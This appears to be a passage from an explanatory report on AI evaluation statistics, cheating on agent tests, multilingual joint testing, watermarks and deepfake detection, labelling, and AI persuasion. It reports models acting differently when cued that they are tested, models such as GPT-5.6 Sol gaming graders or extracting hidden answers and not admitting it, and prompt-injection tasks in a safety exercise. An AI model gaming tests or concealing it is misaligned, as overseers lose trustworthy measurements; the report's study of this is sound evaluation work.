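A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A model that is careful only during tests would pass them and could then harm patients. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for mentions of being tested, but a model that writes nothing about it may still react to the cue. The Network regards measuring this effect as an open research problem.

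To make the test reproducible, the evaluator keeps every prompt and answer, along with the model version, provider, settings and exact version of the test code. Results will still vary a little, because a model can give different answers to the same question even at the setting that should remove randomness. The Network also considers it best practice to agree on the plan before collecting data, so that nobody can change the question after seeing the results.

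Tests would be easiest to repeat if evaluators published everything, but the questions would then end up in models' training data, and the published material could help people misuse a model. Canada's AI safety institute argues for as much transparency as possible, except for sensitive material such as weapons questions and jailbreaks, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

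### How precise is a score of 80%?

Suppose that the pharmacists go on to mark all 200 answers and accept 160, a score of 80%. The simple way to calculate the uncertainty starts with the standard deviation of the individual results. For answers that are either right or wrong, with a success rate p, this is √(p(1 − p)), here √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Dividing it by the square root of the number of questions gives the standard error:

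0.4 / √200 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 5.5 points. The model's score is therefore between 74.5% and 85.5%.

A rival model that gets 168 answers right scores 84%, which is inside that interval. If the two sets of results were independent, the rival could be anywhere from about 3.5 points worse to 11.5 points better. Each model would have to answer about 700 questions before a 4-point difference was clear.

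Because both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can learn more by counting the questions that only one of them got right. If the rival got 8 extra questions right and lost none, luck alone would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. If it gained 28 and lost 20, its score would also be 84%, but luck could easily explain the difference.

These calculations do not specify which questions the 80% refers to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes between two measures. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. The hospital cares about generalized accuracy, because staff will ask about many combinations that are not among the 200.

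The two measures have different uncertainties. Suppose that the model always gets 150 of the questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and gets the other 20 right half the time. Its average score is 80%, with these 95% intervals in percentage points:

| | One answer per question | Ten answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 2.2 either way | 0.7 either way |
| Generalized accuracy | 5.5 either way | 5.1 either way |

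Asking the same questions again shows how the model does on the 20 unstable ones, but it shows little about how the model would do on questions outside the benchmark, which the evaluator needs more questions to estimate. NIST's *New Report* explains that the simple calculation therefore gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

### What mixed models add

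Keller and colleagues propose analysing such data with generalized linear mixed models, which other fields have long used. A simple version estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, as CAISI did when it compared Chinese and American models. A mixed model also treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions, which lets researchers generalize from 200 questions to all similar ones. This requires extra assumptions about the questions, and the intervals can be misleading if those assumptions are badly wrong, though the method provides some ways to check them.

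The researchers tried the mixed model on 22 frontier models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, it estimated roughly the same generalized accuracy as a simple average, but with narrower intervals. The results also show that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a leaderboard can rank models correctly on its own questions without showing which is better in general.

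The method also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the models than its physics and biology ones, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A group of models had the same average score, about 83%, on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their answers to each question were more consistent on the table-reading task than on the logic task. Asking each question several times and taking the most common answer would probably help more on the logic task.

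NIST says that few AI evaluators use mixed models yet. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies them to safety benchmarks to account for repeated answers to the same prompt. Other researchers are trying to reduce the number of repetitions needed. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), a statistical method that used 5 attempts per task came close to the results from 80.

### How a scoring rule changed a result from 11 hours to over 270

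Better statistics do not help if testers can't agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon. UK AISI also estimates time horizons, for cyber tasks, but it uses a success rate of 80% and METR uses 50%, so their figures are not comparable. The horizon measures task difficulty, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that it doesn't measure how long the model keeps running.

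GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
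|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where the test is reliable |

In an invented example, a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 without cheating, solves 6 by cheating and fails 6. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (8 of 14) if the tester excludes those 6 tasks. The horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

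Each rule has a weakness. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other OpenAI benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. This was sensible given the unusable result, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on the developer's own numbers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the usual rule would have put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.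 Anyone who saw only that figure could have underestimated the model.

### What testers have found about cheating

The US centre, then called CAISI, searched the records of its earlier agent tests for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, divide the cases into two types. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, for example on the internet. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task as intended.

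Successful cheating appeared in at most 0.3% of records on two public benchmarks, but in 4.8% on one of CAISI's internal cyber benchmarks. These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed cases. Rates this low would barely affect most scores, so METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol may be extreme, or newer models may cheat more. UK AISI's results give some support to the idea that newer models cheat more. In July 2026 it reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CyberScoop. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, so evaluators need other ways to check for cheating.

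Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes in the tasks and stating the rules clearly in the prompt. Some of these measures have drawbacks. For example, cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up the answers, but it also makes the test less realistic, because many agents will have internet access in real use. Institutes also need to use the same rules, because otherwise an agent would look better at an institute that lets it search the web than at one that doesn't.

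### Why a good average may not be enough

Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a goal of testing. They have tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* divides reliability into consistency between attempts, robustness to changes in wording or environment, predictability of failures, and safety, which depends on how much damage failures do.

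The agents often handled technical faults well, such as a service that didn't respond, but could fail when someone reworded an instruction. Most could not predict which tasks they would complete correctly. A hospital therefore couldn't rely on such an agent to pass difficult cases to a pharmacist.

Mistakes in a benchmark can distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that was confident and right appears overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from a customer service benchmark, the predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

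How much reliability matters depends on the user. A hacking agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, and an attacker may need only one success. An agent that gives correct medical advice 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of being right five times in a row. Evaluators should therefore report results over repeated attempts, giving the chance of at least one success for dangerous abilities and the chance of no failures for products that people depend on.

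### Nine institutes run the same tests

Institutes can also check their methods by all running the same tests. The International Network has done this three times. The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025) and compared automatic judges with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

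The third exercise was the largest and the first to test agents, and the Network released the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member of the Network except the United States, although the testers used CAISI's version of one cyber benchmark. The Network wanted to learn more about testing methods than about the models, which the report doesn't name.

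Singapore led the part on fraud and data leaks. It covered English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, with 156 tasks in each. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website contained an attacker's instructions. Others were vague or risky in a way the user hadn't noticed, such as a request to send information to someone when several contacts had the same name. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not do real damage.

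Two models worked as agents: Model A, which is large and closed, and Model B, which is smaller and has open weights. Human annotators decided whether each agent had acted safely. To pass, an agent had to refuse harmful requests but still help with innocent ones. The institutes' language reports give these overall pass rates:

| Language | Institute that analysed it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
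| English | Singapore, with checks by three other countries | 57% | 24% |
| French | France | 51% | 35% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% |

Each agent attempted each of the 156 tasks only once per language, and the simple margin of error is 6 to 8 points either way, so most of the differences between languages could be chance. The clearest exception is Model B, which scored 11 points higher in French than in English, while Model A did worse in French.

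Even the English score for Model A differs between Canada's analysis (57.1%) and France's (60%), and the report doesn't explain why. One guess is that France left out eight tasks that nobody could judge, which would give 60%.

### Why the results differed

A pass did not always mean that an agent was safe. On tasks with an attacker's hidden instructions, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the models being worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. Many agents that began a harmful task completed it in English but only partly completed it in Farsi. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. This is a failure of construct validity, because the test measured language skill as well as safety.

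Translation caused other differences. Sometimes the translators changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, so the tool failed. Annotators also disagreed about what was safe, for example whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some annotators made a decision even in doubtful cases, while others marked them as impossible to judge.

The two automatic judges also disagreed with the human annotators, one on 15% to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. In one task, the user asked the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. Both judges were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin they were stricter. A correction based on the English results could therefore make the Mandarin results worse.

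A few agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. One produced a false identity for an official application while saying that such simulations should be used responsibly, so it is unclear whether it would have refused a real request.

UK AISI led the cyber part. Together with the EU AI Office and Australia, it tested two open models, E and F, on two capture-the-flag benchmarks, changing one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the token limit. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting. In the prompt experiments, Model E with the standard prompt solved about 67% of one benchmark but about 10% of the other. The harder benchmark was probably too hard to show whether a different prompt helped.

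Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The search can't show how many of the other flagged attempts would have succeeded without the faults, but someone who saw only the final scores would have blamed the models for every failure.

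The testers found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures (settings that make a model's output more random), while Model F hardly changed. The summary of the findings swaps the two models, but readers can spot the mistake because Seah and colleagues also published the detailed results.

### Do AI tests meet the standards of older fields?

The Princeton researchers compare AI testing with aviation, where, before entering service, aircraft systems must meet reliability targets based on how serious a failure would be. AI tests rarely have similar targets. China sets pass marks for chatbots, but these require a fixed share of acceptable answers, so a mild mistake counts the same as a disastrous one.

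Sceptics can also point out that AI evaluators often lack the independence that people expect of safety inspectors. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The more optimistic view is that AI testers can borrow from other fields, as they have with mixed models, human baselines and repeated trials. The Princeton researchers say that testers could adopt their reliability measures now. Joint exercises resemble the comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same sample to find out whose equipment is inaccurate. Older fields have also had to deal with cheating. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and regulators responded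 by testing cars on the road as well.

Current methods are good enough for some decisions and not for others. A hospital choosing between two models can give both the same new questions, have pharmacists mark the answers and calculate the uncertainty. Many errors in the test would affect both models, so the comparison could still be useful. A government deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release has a harder problem. It may have to rely on a test in which the model failed to do something dangerous, but a weak prompt, a broken environment or a low token limit would produce the same result as a harmless model.

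## Can labels, watermarks and detectors identify AI-made content?

When software that looks for AI-made content finds nothing, the result is hard to interpret, as it is with tests for dangerous abilities. If the software finds nothing wrong with a video, the video may be genuine, or the software may have missed a fake. Developers and publishers can help by marking files when they create them, using provenance metadata (signed information about a file's origin and changes) or a watermark (a hidden signal that software can recognise later). Detectors look for traces of AI in the content itself, so they also work on unmarked files.

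In an invented example, a local newspaper receives a photo of a flooded hospital during a storm. The editor has to decide whether the photo is real before publishing it.

### How software signs a file and records edits

The main specification for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. If the photographer's camera supports it, the camera does the following when she takes the picture:

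1. It writes statements about the picture, such as the time and the type of device. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short code that changes if even one bit of the image changes.
3. It lists the assertions and the hash in a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key.
4. It attaches the assertions, the claim and the signature to the file as a "manifest".

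The newspaper's software then recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the public key that matches the secret key. The check fails if anyone has changed the image or an assertion. A successful check does not prove that the assertions are true, and a camera will also sign a photo of a staged scene. Under C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust depends on who signed, so the newspaper still has to decide whether it trusts the signer.

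When the newspaper crops the photo, its editing program exports a new file with a new manifest that lists the edits and keeps the camera's manifest as a record of the source. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends adding a manifest only for significant events, such as creating or exporting a file, because signing takes time and a shorter chain is easier to check. The record therefore summarises the editing.

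Social media platforms often compress uploaded pictures and drop the data attached to them. Without its manifest, the hospital photo looks like a picture that never had one. If a platform keeps the manifest but compresses the image, the hash no longer matches, and the check fails even though nobody has tampered with the picture.

One remedy is a soft binding. *Hard bindings vs soft bindings*, an unofficial guide from imgkey, describes this as a watermark, or a fingerprint of the picture's content, that survives moderate changes. If the newspaper has stored the manifest in a database, software can use the fingerprint to find it. A fingerprint match is less certain than a hash match, because similar pictures can have similar fingerprints.

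### How software places and reads a watermark

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's system of the same name has watermarked over ten billion images and video frames. Developers of such systems usually train two neural networks together. One makes tiny changes across the whole picture, and the other learns to detect them, even after common edits such as compression.

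Other systems add the watermark while the model is generating the picture. AlphaGalileo's *Latent Seal embeds robust watermarks during image generation to support copyright protection* describes one that Chinese researchers published in June 2026. To check a suspicious picture, the provider extracts the watermark and compares it with the original reference.

Whether software detects a watermark depends on how many of the mark's digits must match. In a watermarking competition by JPEG Trust, a project on trustworthy images, the mark is a string of 100 random zeros and ones. If software tries to read such a mark from an unmarked picture, about 50 digits should match by chance. If the software requires 75 matches, and the digits from unmarked pictures behave like coin tosses, it would give a false alarm for about one in 3.5 million unmarked pictures, or about 2,800 in ten billion. With a threshold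 of 60, it would recognise more damaged marks but would flag about 1 in 35 unmarked pictures.

Audio watermarking software similarly adds a very quiet signal, often where louder sounds cover it, and repeats it so that a short clip still contains it. A detector can check a recording piece by piece, so it may find one synthetic sentence in a genuine speech. Background noise or a poor phone line can weaken the signal.

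Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word. In one common method, a secret key and the previous word divide the vocabulary into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Software with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of a text that a person wrote and more of a watermarked one.

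If at least 140 of 200 words come from the half of the vocabulary that a text watermark favours, the probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 100 million. Chance would produce the same share or higher in a 20-word text about 6% of the time. A watermark can therefore identify a long article but not a headline. Factual passages also leave less room for a watermark, because often only one word is right.

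Rewording a text weakens its watermark. In PAN's *Text Watermarking*, a 2026 academic competition, participants had to watermark political speeches. The organisers then altered the texts, and the participants' software had to find the watermarks. The scoring also measured similarity between texts, because an easily detected watermark would be useless if it spoiled the writing.

Reading a watermark usually requires the developer's own detector. When the SynthID paper came out, Google gave only trusted testers access to its verification service. A public service would help a newspaper check content, but it would also let people test whether they had managed to damage a mark. The newspaper would also need a separate detector for each developer's system, and some image generators add no mark. Developers of open models have little control over whether output is marked, because users run the models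 on their own computers.

### What a detector learns and why it ages

A detector is usually a classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories. Developers give it many real and AI-made pictures and adjust it until it scores the AI-made ones higher. They don't specify which features to use, so the classifier may pick up unnatural textures or faint patterns that a generator leaves behind. It may also learn an accidental difference, for example if most of the real pictures in the training data are outdoor scenes and most of the fakes are portraits.

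Many of these traces are specific to certain generators, so the detector misses more fakes when a new generator comes out that doesn't leave them. Compression can also remove the traces.

NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence*, updated in August 2026, describes plans for testing forensic tools. Detectors train on older kinds of fakes and are then tested on both older and newer ones. Some of the test files are blurred or compressed, like footage from social media or a cheap security camera. NIST wants forensic laboratories to retest their tools regularly against new threats and after every software update. It also plans a kit that teaches examiners to run such tests themselves.

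### NIST's test of text detectors

The most detailed government results are for text. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between generators and detectors. Generator teams received up to 45 topics, each with about 25 news articles, and tried to produce summaries of at most 250 words that would pass as human work. Detector teams received these summaries mixed with human-written ones and scored each from 0 (human) to 1 (AI).

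There were 172 registrations, but only 6 generator teams and 11 detector teams took part. Six of the detector teams stayed for all three rounds. The last round had 1,683 summaries, 180 of them written by people.

The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a detector gives a random AI summary a higher score than a random human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The results ranged from perfect to worse than guessing. In the first round, the best detector scored 1.000 against GPT-4 and 0.996 against GPT-3.5, while a few scored below 0.4. In the last round, one detector's score depended heavily on the generator. It scored 0.997 against seven sets of AI summaries and 0.497 against four others. These scores and the error scores that NIST published imply that the detector caught every summary in the seven sets and none in the other four, and wrongly flagged 1 of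 the 180 human summaries. One generator team made all seven sets that the detector caught and two of the four that it missed.

Another team's detector was nearly perfect against at least 26 sets, so a detector can generalise across generators. Detectors tended to score higher in later rounds, although the test sets changed between rounds.

A high AUC does not guarantee useful scores. A detector that gave every human text 0.8 and every AI text 0.9 would have a perfect AUC, but a teacher who read the scores as probabilities would suspect every student of using AI. NIST therefore also measured how far the scores were from the right answers, and several detectors did badly on human texts.

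The pilot's findings may not apply to current models, because NIST's own AI summaries came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The pilot also covered only summaries and left out texts that a person and an AI wrote together. NIST's *Text 2026* scheduled a trial run of a new text challenge for September and October 2026 but gave no dates for the scored phases. In October, NIST listed a new challenge on image watermarks, with image and audio challenges to follow.

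### Why most alarms can be false

How often a detector's alarms are right also depends on how common fakes are. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a platform checks 10,000 items, of which 100 are fake. Its detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items:

- fakes flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- genuine items flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
- share of flags that are right: 95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

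Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. If 100 of 10,000 items are fake, it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine items, so about five out of six flags are wrong. If half of the items are fake, it flags 4,750 fakes and 250 genuine items, and 95% of its flags are right. The same detector could therefore help a fraud investigator who checks only suspicious files and still be a poor choice for a platform that scans everything.

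Half of the platform's flags would be right only if the detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of genuine items. One measure on NIST's leaderboard is the share of AI texts that a detector catches when it wrongly flags 10% of human texts. At that rate, the platform would have 990 false alarms, and even if the detector caught every fake, only 9% of its flags would be right. Test reports would be more useful to platforms if they gave results at much lower false alarm rates.

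### Government tests of deepfake detectors

Governments have published less about detectors for images, video and sound. In 2024, Britain's Deepfake Detection Challenge gave teams eight weeks to work with about two million real and synthetic files. According to the UK government's *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, the challenge received 17 submissions, and tools from four teams went on to benchmark tests and user trials. The organisers concluded that data closer to real cases would have helped. For a later project on a detection tool called EVITA, they focused less on volume and built a reusable "gold standard" dataset.

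Microsoft hosted another challenge, in which more than 350 people, including police and intelligence partners, had to separate real from fake media under time pressure. In February 2026 the UK government announced a framework for testing detectors on impersonation, fraud and sexual images made without consent. The government expects the results to set new standards for industry, according to its *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*. Neither government account gives accuracy figures, so a police force that wants to buy a detector cannot use these accounts to compare products.

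The government justifies this work with an estimate that people shared about eight million deepfakes in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. Its earlier account gives eight million as a projection, while its February account presents it as the actual number. Neither explains how the estimate was made, so it is weak evidence of the problem's size.

*Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), describes the technology as still at an early stage. Accuracy often drops significantly outside controlled tests, according to a summary of the study in *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026) by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. NIST's *GenAI* page on its 2026 deepfake project puts the drop at 45–50%, but doesn't specify which performance measure this refers to.

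NIST is trying to make the test harder for detectors. Its team starts with synthetic faces, which avoids using any real person's likeness. The team then swaps faces, bodies or backgrounds, and makes further changes to mislead detectors while keeping the pictures realistic to people. Face recognition software checks that the swaps are convincing.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests software that checks people's identity remotely, for example by comparing a selfie with a passport photo. Its 2026 round adds a category for deepfakes, including impersonation in video calls, and was due to accept systems from December. DHS planned to ask outside organisations for examples of real attacks, which could keep the test closer to what criminals do, according to Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*. DHS had not published the test protocol when it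 announced the category. It published earlier results without naming the companies but plans to name them in the following round, according to Singal (2026), *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*.

Human experts may still detect deepfakes better than software. A research summary on a website of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security institute, describes a comparison of six public detection tools with experienced investigators, who outperformed every tool. The AI classifiers recognised real images well but missed many deepfakes. Expert review is more useful to a court with one disputed video than to a platform with millions of uploads.

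### What each method proves

| Method | What a positive result proves | How it fails | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance metadata | The holder of a certain key signed these statements about this file | Platforms drop the record, or the signer makes a false statement | Makers of cameras and software, publishers and platforms |
| Watermark | The content very probably came from a system that adds this mark | Editing weakens the mark, or somebody copies it onto genuine content | The developer of the AI system, and whoever runs the detector |
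| Detector | Nothing for certain, as it gives only a score | New generators, compression and low numbers of fakes make the score less reliable | Nobody, although it needs recent examples |

For labels, watermarks and detectors, a negative result is much weaker evidence than a positive one. Most genuine photos have no provenance metadata, many AI-made ones have no watermark, and detectors miss some fakes.

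The methods can support each other. A watermark can help locate a lost manifest, and a detector can pick out files for a person to examine. If the methods conflict, for example because a photo has both a valid camera signature and an AI watermark, a newspaper should find out why before publishing the photo.

### Labelling fakes and proving that something is genuine

A government could get all fakes labeled only if everyone who makes them cooperated. Large AI companies may add marks, especially where the law requires it, but people who make fakes to deceive others have no reason to.

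Proving that something is genuine depends on honest people, who have a reason to cooperate. The photographer at the hospital benefits from signing her picture because she wants others to believe her, and the newspaper can check the signature without knowing anything about the newest image generators. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are forcing governments to rebuild digital trust* reports that policymakers are investing more in this approach, instead of relying only on tools that try to identify fakes after they spread.

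If platforms treated pictures without a digital signature as suspicious, people who can't sign or don't want to would lose credibility although they had done nothing wrong. A witness with an old phone may have the only pictures of an event, and someone who films police violence may be afraid to attach any information to the file. Signatures seem most useful where the source already wants the public to know who it is, as with a government's emergency warnings or a newspaper's own photos.

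Neither approach shows whether a picture is misleading. A genuine photo of a 2019 flood would deceive readers if a newspaper presented it as current, while an AI-made diagram of flood defences could be accurate.

### Do labels change what people believe?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and gave a third no label. The labels made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was.

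Labels can still make people think a text is less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this effect in a nationally representative survey experiment in the UK, but few other effects. Whether the text argued for one side or presented both made no significant difference. A reader can doubt a text and still be influenced by its arguments, so a label on AI-made propaganda might make readers more critical without making the propaganda less effective.

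Labels can also reduce trust in true content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, describes an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which labels reduced trust in headlines even when the headlines were true or written by people. Participants assumed that AI had written the whole text. A newspaper could therefore lose readers' trust by labelling an article in which AI had only improved the wording.

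*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted others less after learning that those people had used AI, whether or not they already suspected it. It also cites a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings as less beautiful and meaningful when they believed AI had made them.

There is less evidence on whether labels affect sharing. One experiment reviewed in the image study found that labels had no significant effect on whether people intended to share a post, though survey intentions may differ from what people do online. Another found that labels reduced belief in AI-made images, but it tested only misleading AI images, so it could not measure whether labels also made people doubt harmless ones or believe false posts with real photos.

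People correctly associated the label "AI Generated" with AI-made content, but they took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. Platforms could therefore use a neutral label for how a picture was made and a separate warning for false claims. The warning would also cover misleading posts that use genuine photos.

Labels could make some false content more believable. If readers get used to seeing labels on AI-made posts, they may assume that a person wrote any post without one and trust it more. The British experiment's researchers raise this possibility, which would be most harmful when only honest developers label their content.

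## What laws and institutions do states use against disinformation?

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive people. The media scholar Daniel Trielli explains in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025) that it differs from misinformation in intent, because people often pass on falsehoods without realising it.

Some states require labels on AI-made content, but in an experiment with 1,601 Americans, labels did not significantly change how persuasive a message was. States have also banned some election deepfakes, required platforms to reduce risks, and set up agencies that expose foreign operations. How much states need these measures depends partly on how well AI persuades people and how many people it reaches.

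### How well AI persuades people in conversation

The most thorough test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at UK AISI, Oxford and two other universities report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders' strategy was to supply information. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes an earlier study that tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people to find out what makes the models persuasive.

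The human persuaders included four world debating champions, and most groups could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance.

| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
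| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

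False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up. A campaign that didn't care about accuracy would therefore lose little by letting the AI invent its evidence.

In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

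In a follow-up 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

The overall effect also depends on how many people use the chatbot. The participants were paid, and most voters would not spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. If a campaign persuaded 1% of voters to do so, average agreement among all voters would rise by only about 0.13 points, and the rise would shrink to about 0.02 points some months later. That could still matter in a very close referendum, or if people talked to the same chatbot every week.

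### AI in the elections of 2024 to 2026

*Don't Panic Yet*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, concludes that AI-made falsehoods did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. It argues, among other reasons, that large audiences are hard to reach and persuade, and that campaigns gain little from using AI to tailor messages to small groups.

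Other counts from 2024 support this. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated around major elections. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers can only rate the fakes they notice.

The use of AI in political advertising has since grown quickly. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026). Its figure for the 2024 cycle was $50,000. The project considers the new figure almost certainly too low because AI use is hard to detect.

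The advertisements' effect on votes is unclear, however, as The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms* reports, and spending doesn't measure it. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP that people might come to doubt everything, including genuine recordings. That doubt would also help politicians who want to dismiss genuine recordings.

Social norms may have done more than law to keep campaigns from using harmful deepfakes in 2024. A report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, found that campaign staff avoided them mainly because they expected voters to punish campaigns that used them. Its co-author Tim Harper says in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that this belief is breaking down, and cites AI videos that President Trump and the White House posted.

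### Labelling duties in the EU, China and India

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it. Organisations and professionals who use the AI must visibly label deepfakes. They must also visibly label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

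If a public relations agency publishes an AI-made video in which a mayor announces the closure of a hospital, it must tell viewers that the video is artificial by the time they first see it. The company behind the video generator must already have added a hidden mark. If a private citizen posts the same video for fun, only the hidden mark is required, because the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes personal use from the disclosure rule. This gap is large because anonymous accounts are a common source of political fakes, but narrowing it would mean regulating private people's posts.

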